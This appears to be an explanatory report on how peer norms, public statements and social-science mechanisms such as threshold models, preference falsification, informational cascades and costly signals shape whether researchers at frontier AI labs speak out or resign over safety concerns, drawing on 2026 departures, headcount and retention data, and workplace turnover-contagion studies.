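# How peer norms and public statements influence researchers leaving AI labs over safety concerns

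## What choices does a worried researcher at an AI lab have?

A frontier lab is a company that trains the most capable general AI models. The best known are OpenAI (which makes ChatGPT), Anthropic (Claude) and Google DeepMind (Gemini). Meta and Elon Musk's xAI compete with them. Some researchers at these companies think the technology could cause a catastrophe, possibly human extinction. A few have said so in public and a few have resigned over it, but most have done neither. Each of them decides what to do while hearing from colleagues, friends at other labs and people in the same position who regularly make public statements.

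Some senior researchers share the worry. Evan Hubinger leads alignment science at Anthropic (alignment is the work of getting an AI system to pursue what its developers intend). In September 2026, he put the chance that AI kills all humans within a decade above 10%, according to *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are 'gambling with our lives'* (Nolan, 2026). Samuel Marks, who leads another Anthropic safety team, added that "the more senior the employee, the more concerned they are." The concern extends beyond Anthropic. In a 2022 AI Impacts survey of machine learning researchers, the typical respondent gave a 5% chance that AI advances would cause extinction or something similarly severe.

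Technical staff at a lab fall roughly into two groups. Capabilities researchers make the models more powerful, and their work includes pretraining, the first and largest stage of training. Safety researchers try to make the models controllable and prevent them from causing serious harm. In March 2026, the Bloomberg columnist Parmy Olson roughly estimated in *Anthropic, OpenAI Talk Safety. Headcounts Don’t* that OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic and xAI together had about 373 full-time safety staff among more than 11,000 employees, or 3.4%, according to Mentat's *Safety's rounding error*. The estimate doesn't use a firm definition of safety work, and executives at OpenAI and Anthropic dispute that the two kinds of work conflict, since more powerful models also seem to follow users' intentions better most of the time. Even so, the division matters for anyone thinking of quitting, because a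 capabilities researcher who leaves takes skill away from the race to build more powerful models, while a safety researcher who leaves takes it away from the effort to prevent serious harm from them.

People who fear AI but work on it usually reason that someone will build very powerful AI whatever any one person does, that the outcome depends on how careful the leading developer is, and that they can therefore do the most good by helping a careful developer stay in front. Jacob Coxon, who resigned from Anthropic in September 2026, said his colleagues there held this theory and were "locked in a race to get there first" because of it. Anthropic's legal form reflects the same idea. Its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), filed before it sold shares to the public, gives the company's purpose as "responsible development and maintenance of advanced AI for the long-term benefit of humanity".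 *Anthropic’s S-1 shows $16.3 billion in revenue* (Nolan, 2026) reports that the company also warned investors that many employees had joined for the safety mission and might leave if they came to feel that Anthropic was not living up to it.

### Exit, voice and loyalty

The standard vocabulary for this kind of decision comes from the economist Albert Hirschman's *Exit, Voice, and Loyalty* (1970), which describes how customers and members respond when a firm or an organisation gets worse. They can leave, which Hirschman called exit, or they can try to change the organisation by objecting, which he called voice. Loyalty is the attachment that makes people put off leaving, and it gives voice time to work. A loyal member may even be the one who complains most. Hirschman also noticed that the people who care most about quality are often the first to leave, so the organisation loses its strongest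 critics.

Hirschman thought that when people can't escape an organisation's effects by leaving it, their real choice is whether to voice their objections from inside or outside. This fits AI labs unusually well, because a researcher who expects AI to endanger everyone gains no personal protection by resigning.

In practice a worried researcher has five options.

- Keep quiet. Silence becomes visible mostly when it ends: Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of the neural networks behind modern AI, left Google in 2023 so that he could speak freely about the risks, which implies that he had been holding something back.
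- Object inside. Ryan Beiermeister, a safety executive at OpenAI, opposed an "adult mode" that would allow pornographic content on ChatGPT, and OpenAI later fired her, though CNN relayed the company's statement that the firing had nothing to do with any issue she had raised.
- Speak publicly while employed. Marks posted a thread about extinction risk in September 2026, in a personal capacity, and kept his job at Anthropic.
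- Leave quietly. Two co-founders of xAI announced their departures within 24 hours of each other in February 2026 without making their reasons clear, and safety may have had nothing to do with it.
- Leave with a public statement. Zoë Hitzig resigned from OpenAI the same week in a *New York Times* essay that set out her "deep reservations" about its advertising strategy.

People combine these options and move between them. Coxon worked on training methods at OpenAI, moved to Anthropic, and then publicly resigned. Safety concerns also range from the manipulation of users, which Hitzig wrote about, to the survival of humanity, which Coxon wrote about.

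Worried researchers can leave together and start a company, as Anthropic's founders did. Seven people left OpenAI over differences about its direction on safety and set up Anthropic in 2021, according to the investment site inter.capital. They included Dario Amodei, OpenAI's vice president of research, and his sister Daniela, its vice president of safety and policy. Unlike a researcher who resigns alone, each of them left with trusted colleagues and had work to go to, so nobody had to be the only dissenter. They also stayed in frontier AI by building a competitor to OpenAI. By late 2026 the company was worth about $1 trillion and, as *Inside Anthropic's culture clash* (Nolan, 2026) reported, was losing allies in the safety movement that had helped to create it. Researchers who later became unhappy with safety at OpenAI could move to a rival founded over the same complaint.

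Hinton's exit had almost none of these features. He was 75, he left alone, and he founded no rival. According to *Why did this AI doomer moment break the internet* (Lichtenberg, 2026), he told *The New York Times* that he had once thought general AI was decades away but no longer did, and he put the odds of an AI-driven catastrophe at 10% to 20%. But he also wrote at the time that Google had acted very responsibly. His concerns were about the technology and the whole industry, and he left so that he could speak about them, which a senior employee cannot easily do without involving the employer.

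### What colleagues do and what they approve of

Social psychologists distinguish descriptive norms, which are what people believe their peers do, from injunctive norms, which are what people believe their peers approve or disapprove of. The two often agree, but Anthropic in September 2026 is a good example of how they can differ.

A researcher at Coxon's lab who shared his fears would have seen two conflicting norms in the week he resigned. The descriptive norm, what colleagues did, favoured staying and building. Nearly everyone came to work the next day, including people who put the risk of extinction above 10%. The injunctive norm, what colleagues seemed to approve of, favoured open criticism of the whole enterprise, at least among three safety researchers. Hubinger publicly wrote that "Jacob is correct here", Marks posted in support, and Joe Benton called the account "broadly accurate".

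Three posts are too few to show what employees think at a company with thousands of them, and colleagues who disapproved had less reason to say so publicly. Hubinger, Marks and Benton agreed with much of what Coxon said about the danger, but that doesn't mean they endorsed his resignation. They stayed at the company, and a colleague could have read their response as approval for speaking out, for leaving, or only for speaking out while staying.

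### The main episodes since 2020

The table lists the episodes that come up most often. The source for the last entry is *OpenAI safety expert quits* (2026), an article from the popular news site LADbible.

| Date | Lab | What happened | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2020–21 | OpenAI | Seven people leave over its direction on safety and found Anthropic | inter.capital |
| May 2023 | Google | Geoffrey Hinton leaves in order to speak freely about AI risk | Lichtenberg |
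| May 2024 | OpenAI | Chief scientist Ilya Sutskever and safety researcher Jan Leike resign amid disputes over safety | Lichtenberg |
| February 2026 | Anthropic, OpenAI | Mrinank Sharma leaves Anthropic with a public letter; Zoë Hitzig leaves OpenAI with an essay | CNN |
| July 2026 | Several | More than 1,100 employees sign a letter asking the US government to support tools for pacing AI development | Lichtenberg |
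| September 2026 | Anthropic | Jacob Coxon resigns, accusing the labs of "gambling with our lives" | Nolan |
| October 2026 | OpenAI | News of the exit of safety systems lead David Robinson, who cites the risks of rapid acceleration | LADbible |

### Why famous cases cannot give a rate

The table includes only people the public noticed, and public attention is very uneven. Coxon's post drew more than 100 million views within days. Leike's 2024 post, which Lichtenberg calls nearly identical, drew 6.1 million, and Sharma's letter reached roughly 1 million in its first 48 hours. The table leaves out people who resign and tell a manager the real reason but post nothing, as well as those who draft a resignation letter, talk it over with a friend and decide to stay.

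Nobody has published how many researchers have left AI labs over safety, or how many were worried enough to consider leaving, so we can't calculate how often worried researchers leave. The available figures cover only total headcount and turnover for all reasons combined.

Anthropic had 5,300 employees at the end of September 2026. OpenAI had about 4,500 in March and planned to reach about 8,000 by the end of the year (Tetley, 2026, *OpenAI plans to almost double its headcount this year, FT says*). Many of these people work in sales, finance or law, so a better denominator is the 20,900 people in research and advanced engineering roles whom the data firm Zeki tracked at ten AI companies in August 2026 (Nolan, 2026, *Google DeepMind is losing its grip on elite AI talent*). Zeki leaves out managers and relies on public information, so it may miss some staff.

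Zeki measured turnover by comparing hires with departures. The venture capital firm SignalFire (2025) looked at how many recruits were still at a company two years later, and TechRepublic's *Highest Staff Retention Rate of AI Giants is This Startup* lists the results.

| Company | Hires per departure, research and engineering (Nolan) | Staff still there after two years (TechRepublic) |
|---|---|---|
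| Anthropic | 22 (2025) | 80% |
| Google DeepMind | about 2 (third quarter of 2026) | 78% |
| OpenAI | 5.7 (2025) | 67% |
| Meta | 3 (2025) | 64% |

A company that hires very fast will look good on the first measure even if many people leave. To correct for this, suppose a workforce grows by a fraction *g* in a year and the company makes *r* hires for each departure. Departures are then *g*/(*r* − 1) of the staff it started with. Zeki puts annual growth in research and engineering staff at 152% for Anthropic and 97% for OpenAI, which gives yearly losses of about 7% at Anthropic and 21% at OpenAI. The two-year retention figures, converted to a single year, give about 11% and 18%. The results of the two methods are fairly close, though they are rough because Zeki's growth rates go back to 2022 and its ratios cover only 2025. SignalFire (2026) found attrition of about 9% among engineers at large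 technology companies, so Anthropic's losses look ordinary and OpenAI's are higher.

The retention figures are also limited because they cover only people who joined between 2021 and early 2023. Anthropic had only about 940 employees at the end of 2024, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Reached 5,300 Employees as Revenue per Employee Topped $6.6 Million* (2026). Most of its current staff therefore joined after the period the 80% covers, when the company was much larger and richer.

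Even so, the famous cases are probably a small share of all departures. A company with 5,300 employees and a yearly loss of 7% to 11% would lose roughly 370 to 580 people a year, while the table above lists two people from Anthropic for 2026. Among the hundreds of others, anywhere from none to dozens might have left over safety.

Reporting on ordinary departures suggests that motives other than safety are common. Current and former DeepMind staff told Nolan that people were leaving because of cash offers, shares in rivals that had not yet gone public, and sinking morale. Zeki's researchers pointed to tighter rules on publishing research. Of those who left DeepMind in the year to August 2026, 25% went to Anthropic, 21% to Meta and 14% to OpenAI. Researchers also move to more aggressive projects. Lilian Weng, who once led safety systems at OpenAI, left the start-up Thinking Machines in the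 summer of 2026 and was reportedly returning to OpenAI to work on AI that helps to improve its own successors, according to Axios' *AI's talent wars have a loyalty problem* (2026). A researcher who moves from DeepMind to Anthropic may want a more safety-minded employer, valuable shares or the company of friends who have already gone, and the turnover data do not distinguish between these motives.

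## How can one person's statement change what colleagues do?

A researcher who leaves a lab after a friend does may be responding to the friend's choice, or may have had the same reasons for leaving. To tell which, we need to know how colleagues would influence each other and what evidence that would leave. Social scientists have proposed several mechanisms, mostly to explain riots, revolutions and fads. In some, one person's statement makes it safer for others to act, while in others it changes what people believe about the danger or about their colleagues' views of it.

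### Thresholds

The sociologist Mark Granovetter (1978), in *Threshold Models of Collective Behavior*, studied acts whose costs and benefits depend on how many other people do them. Joining a riot, for example, carries less risk of arrest when the crowd is large. He defined a person's threshold as the number or proportion of others who must act before that person will. At that point, the benefits of joining begin to outweigh the costs for that person.

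In a hypothetical team of ten at an AI lab, everyone is worried about safety, and their thresholds run from 0 to 9. The person with threshold 0 speaks out even if nobody else does. That prompts the person with threshold 1, then the two of them prompt the person with threshold 2, and so on until all ten have spoken. If the person with threshold 1 is replaced by someone with threshold 2, the person with threshold 0 still speaks, but everyone else is waiting for at least two others, so nobody joins in. The average threshold rises only from 4.5 to 4.6, but the number of people speaking falls from ten to one. In Granovetter's own example, a crowd of 100, the same change reduced the number of rioters from 100 to one.

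He concluded that "it is hazardous to infer individual dispositions from aggregate outcomes." The staff of a lab where one person resigns and nobody follows may have almost the same worries as the staff of a lab where half a team resigns.

The general rule is short. Let *F*(*x*) be the share of the group whose threshold is *x* or lower, and let *r*(*t*) be the share who have acted by time *t*. Then

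*r*(*t* + 1) = *F*(*r*(*t*)),

and the process stops when it reaches a share *r* for which *F*(*r*) = *r*. Granovetter also applied this to a more natural group, 100 people whose thresholds form a bell curve around an average of 25. If the standard deviation of the curve is 12, the rule gives about four people acting. If it is 13, practically everyone acts, because a slightly wider curve puts a few more people at the very low end, where the process has to start. No survey of staff opinion is precise enough to tell those two groups apart.

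Thresholds also give some idea of who will act early and who will act late. Granovetter expected teachers without tenure to join a strike later than teachers with it, because they risk more if few others strike. At a lab, recent hires who have yet to earn most of their shares should likewise act late. A person will also have different thresholds for speaking and for quitting. Speaking is safer when many others do it, because a company can't easily punish a hundred critics. Numbers protect people who quit much less, because they lose their pay and unearned shares however many others leave. Threshold effects should therefore be stronger for speaking. The exception is a group that leaves to work together, as Anthropic's founders did, because each member benefits when the others come too.

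In the model, people watch one another but can't make plans together. In the team where only one person spoke, every member's condition would have been met if all ten had spoken at once, so a frank conversation beforehand could have changed the result. Nobody can see thresholds in advance, either, and afterwards one can always choose a set that fits what happened. Tom Slee (2012), in *What Cascade Theories Don’t Tell Us*, traced popular talk of a "Twitter Revolution" in the Arab Spring back to Granovetter and later theorists, and complained that "important things have been lost". The same caution applies to AI labs, where nobody has published measurements of what staff would need to see before they spoke or left.

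### Hidden agreement

Colleagues may also be closer to acting than any of them realises, because many people can privately hold a view while each wrongly thinks that few others do. This is called pluralistic ignorance. In *Sparks and prairie fires*, the economist Timur Kuran (1989) explained how it can last. People hide opinions that seem unpopular, which he called preference falsification, and this makes those opinions look even less popular.

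In Kuran's model, a person deciding what to say in public weighs reputation against integrity:

*V* = *R* + *N*

Here *V* is how attractive a public position is. *R* is the approval it earns, which grows with the number of people who visibly hold it, and *N* is the satisfaction of being honest, which shrinks as the public position moves away from the private one. While the opposition looks small, *R* is higher for supporting the government, so even people who hate it may support it in public. When the opposition grows a little, the people with the strongest private objections switch sides, because pretending lowers their *N* the most. This makes opposition more respectable, and people with milder objections follow.

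Kuran wanted to explain why revolutions surprise almost everybody and then look inevitable. His main case was Iran. In September 1977, 16 months before the Shah fell, a CIA study described the country as an island of stability. The revolution's leader, Ayatollah Khomeini, privately told associates in the spring of 1978 that the Shah would survive. In *Now out of Never* (1991), Kuran gave a similar account of the fall of communism in Eastern Europe, where people who hid their dislike of their governments had "misled everyone, including themselves". Such collapses are uncommon, and a computer simulation of Kuran's theory in *When Do Institutions Suddenly Collapse?* reproduced the pattern of rare but sweeping change. The theory therefore leads us to expect that people will stay silent most of the time.

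The theory suggests that silence in a lab is poor evidence of contentment. It also suggests that people who speak up after a colleague will say they had long held the view and are relieved to stop hiding it, which an interviewer could check. Kuran told the political scientist Yascha Mounk that people who falsify their preferences "do not like to do it." He assumed that people don't speak up in the hope of changing the outcome, since one citizen hardly affects a revolution. That assumption fits labs less well, because a senior safety researcher may have good reason to think that speaking up will make a difference.

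Experimental evidence suggests that correcting people's beliefs about their peers can change their behaviour. Schroeder and Prentice (1998) studied new university students at a time when students commonly overestimated how comfortable their peers were with campus drinking. Some discussed this mistake, while others discussed how individuals make decisions when drinking. Four to six months later, the first group reported drinking significantly less than the second. The results also suggested that they felt less bound by the drinking norm. However, the study relied on students' reports of their own drinking, and a researcher criticising an employer is much more visible than a student drinking less.

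One dissenter can also break an apparent consensus. *Availability Cascades and Risk Regulation* (Kuran and Sunstein, 1999) describes an experiment in which the psychologist Solomon Asch asked people to match the lengths of lines, an easy task, after they heard actors unanimously give a wrong answer. The subjects went along with the wrong answer about a third of the time, but did so much less often when a single actor disagreed with the others.

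It isn't clear how much pluralistic ignorance there was at Anthropic in September 2026. The danger was hardly a secret there, since Jacob Coxon said in his resignation post that his colleagues already believed in it. But employees may have misjudged how their colleagues would regard someone who spoke about it publicly or left over it. They could have learned more about that from the public support of Evan Hubinger and others than from the post itself.

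### Why private conversations are not enough

People can all be worried, know that the others are worried, and still not act. Suppose Ada, Ben and Cara will each sign a critical statement only if they are sure the other two will sign. Each has talked privately with the other two, so all three know that all three are worried. But Ada doesn't know that Ben and Cara have talked. For all she knows, Ben thinks Cara is content, so he will refuse to sign, in which case Ada shouldn't sign either. Ben and Cara can reason the same way.

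They lack common knowledge, which means that everyone knows a thing, knows that the others know it, knows that the others know that, and so on. If Ada says "the three of us are all worried about this" while they are sitting at one table, it becomes common knowledge at once. A team of ten has 45 pairs, and even if every pair talked privately, those conversations would not create the common knowledge that one remark at a team meeting does.

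Kuran and Sunstein make a related distinction between private views and public statements. A private view can spread only slowly, through the few people close to whoever holds it, while a public statement can affect thousands of people immediately. Their example is an official who studies a waste dump and decides it is safe. His conclusion cannot reassure frightened residents until he announces it. They add that a public statement, including his, can differ from what the speaker thinks.

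A statement can become common knowledge within a company without reaching a worldwide audience. Coxon's post spread so widely that any employee of a frontier lab could assume every colleague had seen it. Far fewer people saw Jan Leike's 2024 post, but his colleagues at OpenAI very probably all knew about it too. The extra reach of Coxon's post should therefore have mattered less within Anthropic than between labs and among the public.

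### Learning from what others do

Colleagues' choices can also serve as evidence about whether the danger is real or whether leaving is wise. Bikhchandani, Hirshleifer and Welch (1992) showed in *A Theory of Fads, Fashion, Custom, and Cultural Change as Informational Cascades* how sensible people who learn from others' choices can end up ignoring what they know themselves, a result they called an informational cascade. A journal referee who hears that another journal rejected a paper will lean towards rejecting it, and one who hears of two rejections will lean further, even though the earlier referees might both have been mistaken.

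In a simple example, three researchers, Dana, Eli and Fay, decide in turn whether to leave a lab. Leaving is either right for all three or wrong for all three, and at the start the odds are even. Each has private evidence, such as an internal test result or a talk with a manager, that points to the right choice two times in three.

1. Dana's evidence points to leaving, so she leaves.
2. Eli's evidence also points to leaving, so he leaves. (Had it pointed to staying, it would have cancelled Dana's, and we assume he would then have gone by his own.)
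3. Fay sees both departures and works out that Dana and Eli each had evidence for leaving. Evidence for leaving turns up with a probability of 2/3 if leaving is right and 1/3 if it is wrong, so each piece doubles the odds. They now stand at 4 to 1.
4. Fay's own evidence points to staying, which halves the odds to 2 to 1. She leaves anyway.

Fay would have left whatever her evidence, so anyone deciding after her learns nothing from her departure and faces the same odds of 4 to 1 before looking at their own evidence. They all leave too, however many of them have private reasons to stay. In the original paper, an undecided person tosses a coin, which makes Eli's departure slightly less informative. Fay's odds are then 5 to 4, and she still leaves.

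One cascade in five goes the wrong way. Dana and Eli are both right with a probability of 4/9 and both wrong with a probability of 1/9, and if they disagree, the process in effect starts again with the next two people. Adding more people doesn't reduce that rate. If eleven people instead shared their private evidence and went with the majority, they would be right 88% of the time, and a larger group would be right more often.

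Cascades are also fragile. Even if a thousand people follow Dana and Eli, the cascade still rests on only two pieces of evidence. One public piece of evidence for staying, as strong as any single person's, lowers the odds in favour of leaving from 4:1 to 2:1. A newcomer whose own evidence also favours staying is then undecided, so private evidence can affect decisions again. Bikhchandani and colleagues describe a farming example that may have worked like this. In a New Mexico village, the share of growers planting a new hybrid corn rose from nothing in 1945 to 60% in 1947, then fell to 3% two years later, when the villagers decided that it tasted worse.

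In this model, much depends on who leaves first. Suppose Dana's evidence is right three times in four, everybody knows it, and she leaves. Eli has ordinary evidence for staying, but the odds are now 3 to 2 in favour of leaving, so Eli follows her. A single departure is then enough to start a cascade. By this logic, a chief scientist's exit, such as Ilya Sutskever's from OpenAI, should persuade more colleagues than a recent hire's.

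Copying should be weaker in real labs than in the model. In the model, people see what others do but not why, on the ground that "actions speak louder than words." But researchers talk constantly, and a public resignation comes with reasons. When people can examine the evidence behind earlier choices, a long enough run of contrary evidence will reverse the group's choice. A colleague who reads a detailed letter can also reject its argument. By that reasoning, unexplained departures are more likely than explained ones to start blind copying. However, colleagues will learn less from an unexplained departure if they suspect it had nothing to do with safety.

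Staying is also a visible choice that can influence colleagues. A new employee with private doubts may see hundreds of capable people come to work every day and conclude that the doubts must be mistaken. If many employees reason this way, the result is a cascade of staying, which the theory allows as well as a cascade of departures. The cascade of staying would be weak, because people stay for salaries, friends and habit as well as from a considered view of the danger.

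### Repetition and reputation

Kuran and Sunstein describe a broader process, the availability cascade, which combines learning from others with wanting their approval. It begins with the availability heuristic, a mental shortcut in which people judge how likely something is by how easily they can think of examples. In the 1990s many Americans feared industrial waste dumps far more than deer, although collisions with deer killed 100 people in 1996. The news covered waste dumps heavily and deer very little. When people talk about a danger, examples of it come to mind more easily, so it seems more likely and more people talk about it.

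Some of those who join in have changed their minds, while others only want to fit in. Kuran and Sunstein call the second process a reputational cascade, in which people endorse what seems to be the accepted view to win praise or avoid censure. Such cascades can be local, shaping what one group says without affecting the wider society. In a company, a safety team could come to take high risk estimates as a sign of seriousness, while a product team takes them as a sign of disloyalty. Members of either team would then seem, from their public statements, to agree more than they do.

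Lichtenberg applied the idea to Coxon's post. A cascade can spread a false warning as easily as a true one, so the number of views doesn't show whether Coxon was right. Public anger about data centres had also been growing for months, so the post found a more receptive audience than earlier warnings had.

The post may not have had the same effect on his former colleagues. Kuran and Sunstein note that people with a lot of information of their own may not be swayed by a cascade, and staff at a frontier lab know more about its models than nearly anyone outside. They should be less likely than the public to change their estimate of the danger because of a popular post. But their knowledge doesn't stop them from wanting their colleagues' approval, and they may want it more than most people do, since many of their friends and future employers work in the same small field.

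### Statements that cost something

All these mechanisms depend on colleagues believing that a statement is sincere. Warnings about AI risk are particularly open to doubt because claiming that a product could end humanity also means claiming that it is extremely powerful, so sceptics often suspect advertising. Coxon addressed this suspicion directly in the post, writing, "This is not a marketing stunt."

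A costly signal is an act that people believe because it requires a sacrifice that an insincere person would be less likely to make. The economist Michael Spence worked out the idea in 1973 for job seekers. An employer can infer something about ability from a degree if less able people find degrees harder to earn. The same reasoning applies to warnings. Suppose, in an invented example, that colleagues start out thinking a warning is as likely to be insincere as sincere. If 80% of sincere people and 40% of insincere people would post such a warning, the post raises the odds of sincerity only to 2 to 1. If 20% of sincere people but only 2% of insincere people would give up a large holding of shares in order to speak, doing so raises the odds to 10 to 1. Most sincere people would not make that sacrifice either, so colleagues can infer little about the sincerity of someone who doesn't.

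Giving up a job or shares persuades colleagues more than words alone, but it can be less persuasive if the person has a better-paid job waiting, may gain fame or a book contract, or is already so rich that the loss hardly matters. Coxon left two months before any of his Anthropic shares would have vested, according to Axios' *Scoop* (2026), though he kept shares in OpenAI. Earlier researchers who resigned over safety, many of them from Google, had worked for years and presumably already secured their stock, so they had less to lose by speaking. Colleagues also have to know about a sacrifice before it can influence them, and many people who give something up never mention it.

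People who speak out and keep their jobs can also signal conviction by taking a personal risk. The Anthropic researchers who publicly backed Coxon risked their standing with their employer, while outsiders who agreed with him did not. How much they risked depends on the company. If a lab tolerates open criticism, more of its staff will criticise it, but each criticism reveals less about how strongly the speaker feels.

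When someone makes a sacrifice to support a claim, it is evidence that they believe the claim, but a sincere person can be badly informed and wrong. A dramatic sacrifice may also convince colleagues while discouraging them from doing the same, because it reminds them what they would lose by leaving. We should expect such sacrifices to lead more colleagues to agree, and perhaps to speak openly, than to resign.

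### Why a statement may move nobody

If everyone benefits when somebody raises an alarm, each person would prefer that somebody else did it. Game theorists call this the volunteer's dilemma. Suppose that each of *N* colleagues gains *b* if at least one of them speaks, and that speaking costs the speaker *c*, which is less than *b*. If they can't coordinate and all follow the same strategy, the chance that nobody speaks is

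(*c*/*b*)^(*N*/(*N* − 1)).

If whoever speaks loses half as much as each person stands to gain, two colleagues both stay silent 25% of the time, and ten colleagues all stay silent 46% of the time. A bigger team has more people who could speak, but each relies more on the others to do it. Bikhchandani and colleagues find a similar temptation to wait in decisions under uncertainty, where everybody can learn from whoever decides first. They expect the best-informed person to go first, since that person gains least from waiting.

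In Granovetter's model, each new speaker makes the next one more likely, whereas here the first speaker relieves everyone else of the duty to speak. Which of these happens should depend on the statement's purpose. One person is enough to disclose a fact, such as a test that a company skipped, and others may then feel free to stay quiet. But showing how many employees share a concern takes more than one speaker, and each additional name helps.

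Colleagues and managers may also decide that the speaker is odd. Granovetter's two crowds differed by only one person, but he imagined newspapers describing the crowd where everyone joined as radicals, and the other as "a demented troublemaker" watched by solid citizens. According to Kuran, the Shah was still mistakenly dismissing demonstrators in June 1978 as a fanatical fringe with no wider appeal. At a lab, a lone critic known for gloomy views may influence few people, because colleagues with ordinary views learn little about what people like themselves think. The same criticism would be harder to dismiss if it came from a cautious manager with a long record at the company.

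A statement can also cause a backlash. Kuran and Sunstein describe someone who privately accepts a warning but pretends to be calm, for fear of annoying a newspaper columnist who could damage her career. If enough people do the same, a community may dismiss a real danger. An angry reaction from a lab's leaders could likewise silence staff who had been thinking of speaking, even if it changed nobody's mind about the risk. Silence from colleagues can also discourage critics. If someone criticises the company at a meeting and nobody replies, some of those present will assume that nobody agrees, when they know only that nobody was willing to agree aloud. The next critic will then need more courage to speak.

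A statement's effect on colleagues also depends on its form. A critic who stays can keep talking to colleagues, answer objections and support the next person who speaks. When a critic resigns, the group loses one of the members most willing to speak before others do. Signing a joint letter anonymously lowers each person's risk but weakens the signal.

### Telling the mechanisms apart

Several people may also act alike because of a shared event, such as a safety incident or a policy change, without influencing one another. Kuran and Sunstein offer one way to recognise this. A cascade requires people who differ in how readily they respond to others, so that some move early and others late. If everyone responded in the same way, new information would produce "a sudden collective shift by independent actors" rather than a cascade. The test is imperfect because people can also take different amounts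 of time to react to the same event. A researcher who needs a month to find a new job will seem to be following one who needed a week. It also helps to look at who acts. Influence should be strongest among people who knew the speaker or saw the statement, while a shared event should affect people with no connection to the speaker just as much.

| Mechanism | Timing | Who follows | Speak or quit? |
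|---|---|---|---|
| Thresholds | One after another, stopping wherever there is a gap | People with little to lose first, recent hires later | Mostly speak, since numbers protect speakers more than leavers |
| Hidden agreement | A long silence, then a burst after a public statement | People who already held the view, the most convinced first | Speak |
| Information cascade | Soon after the first few visible choices, with quick reversals if new evidence appears | People with weak evidence of their own | Whatever they saw others do, including staying |
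| Availability cascade | Growing as the topic fills conversation and the news | People who rely on what they hear, or who want the group's approval | Speak |
| Costly signal | After the sacrifice becomes known | People who had doubted the speaker's sincerity | Speak more than quit, since quitting looks no cheaper |
| Leaving it to others | A pause after the first statement | Few people, unless numbers clearly matter | Neither |
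| Dismissal or backlash | Silence, or replies from the other side | Few people, and privately sympathetic colleagues hide their views | Neither, or a quiet exit |
| Shared event without influence | Soon after the event, whether or not anyone has spoken | Those whom the event affects most, including strangers to the speaker | Either |

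## What do studies of other workplaces show about peers, dissent and quitting?

Most research on whether quitting spreads between colleagues comes from restaurants, shops, hotels and banks, where many people leave and employers keep good records. These studies cover real decisions with serious consequences, but it is hard to tell from them whether one departure caused another. Research on speaking up relies more on laboratory experiments and on surveys about wrongdoing at work. The experiments provide better evidence of cause and effect, but the acts they measure usually have much less serious consequences than criticising an employer.

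### When friends leave

David Krackhardt and Lyman Porter did some of the earliest work, in fast-food restaurants, where they mapped who talked to whom and then tracked who left. In *The Snowball Effect* (1986), they reported that departures came in clusters. People who left around the same time tended to have similar patterns of contact with their coworkers, whether or not they were friends with each other. Krackhardt and Porter concluded that "turnover itself causes more turnover", which Porter and Rigby (2021) use as the simplest definition of turnover contagion in *The turnover contagion process*.

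Their earlier paper, *When Friends Leave* (1985), found that employees who had been close to the people who left became more satisfied with their jobs and more committed to the restaurant. Perhaps the leavers had been complaining, and their friends heard fewer complaints after they left. People may also look for reasons to justify staying after a friend leaves. If the same thing happens at an AI lab, a researcher's resignation could make their closest colleagues more content with the company.

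Friendship also keeps people in their jobs. *Predicting employee turnover from friendship networks* followed 40 workers at a fast-food restaurant for three months and found that those who named more friends were less likely to leave. *Exit Ripple Effects* (2024) found that after an employee left, people who had been in contact with them communicated less with their other colleagues, especially when the organisation was under stress. A departure may therefore weaken colleagues' attachment to the workplace, but it also leaves fewer conversations through which the idea of leaving could spread.

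These samples are small, and fast-food workers can usually change jobs easily. Porter and Rigby found 42 papers relevant to turnover contagion, but many provide only indirect evidence, because they link a person's quitting to what colleagues think or do before leaving. Only six deal with the departure of a leader or mentor, the case most relevant to a well-known researcher's resignation.

### When colleagues look for other jobs

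*Turnover Contagion* (Felps, Mitchell and colleagues, 2009) is the best-known study of how quitting spreads among coworkers. It builds on the idea of job embeddedness, which covers how well people fit their job and community, how many ties they have there, and what they would give up by leaving. Someone can dislike a job and still be deeply embedded in it, for example because their family has roots in the town. The researchers expected people to quit more often when their colleagues were less embedded.

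Researchers first surveyed 8,663 employees in more than 1,000 departments of a company that ran golf courses, clubs and resorts. Over the next 18 months, 23% of them quit. The researchers then surveyed 234 employees at 45 branches of a bank in the American Midwest, 60 of whom quit within two years. In both places, people whose colleagues were more embedded in their jobs were less likely to leave. This held after the researchers allowed for each person's own embeddedness, satisfaction and commitment, as well as age, length of service and local unemployment.

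When colleagues' embeddedness was one standard deviation higher, the yearly chance of quitting was 8.5% rather than 15.4% at the leisure company, and 4.2% rather than 12.9% at the bank. Colleagues' average job satisfaction made no significant difference once the model included embeddedness. This suggests that having unhappy colleagues matters less than having colleagues who seem ready to leave.

At the bank, the researchers also asked about ten kinds of job hunting, such as revising a CV, going to an interview and talking to colleagues about getting a new job. When they added colleagues' job hunting to the model, colleagues' embeddedness was no longer a significant predictor. This fits the idea that people become more ready to leave when they see and hear others preparing to leave. In 11 discussion groups at the two companies, staff mentioned 158 reasons for leaving without being asked to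 criticise their employer. Less embedded groups mentioned more reasons, and talk of leaving seemed more acceptable at sites where many people had already left.

There are reasons to be cautious about these results, and the direction of the finding is more believable than its size. Felps and colleagues did not record what anyone saw or heard a colleague do. They also had no measures of leadership quality or pay policy, and a bad branch manager could easily make everyone in the branch update their CVs. The final bank model uses 17 predictors to explain 60 departures, which makes its estimates unstable. The size of the effect at the leisure company is also hard to reconcile with the paper's regression table. If the table's coefficient is an ordinary logistic one, a one-standard-deviation increase in embeddedness would lower yearly quitting only from 15.4% to about 13.4%.

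### What happens after a colleague quits, is fired or is laid off

A much larger study, *Who Is Leaving and Why?* (Sajjadiani, Kammeyer-Mueller and Benson, 2023), followed 1,620 shops for 22 months and estimated how many employees quit after each kind of exit. The data covered roughly a million employees, according to UBC's *When employees leave their jobs, coworkers call it quits*.

| Event | Further quits, on average | Pattern |
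|---|---|---|
| An employee quits | 0.23 | Moderate but lasting |
| An employer dismisses someone | 0.17 | Weakest overall |
| A layoff | 2.2 | Strongest and most immediate |

A chain of departures keeps itself going only if each one leads, on average, to at least one more. At 0.23 further quits per departure, a hundred people quitting would lead to about 23 more quits, and the process would die out. But the effect was uneven. Sajjadiani and colleagues found that it was concentrated among workers of similar performance, so when a strong performer left, those who followed were mostly other strong performers. According to UBC, Sajjadiani attributes this to strong performers taking a colleague's resignation as a sign of better opportunities elsewhere and starting to look for them.

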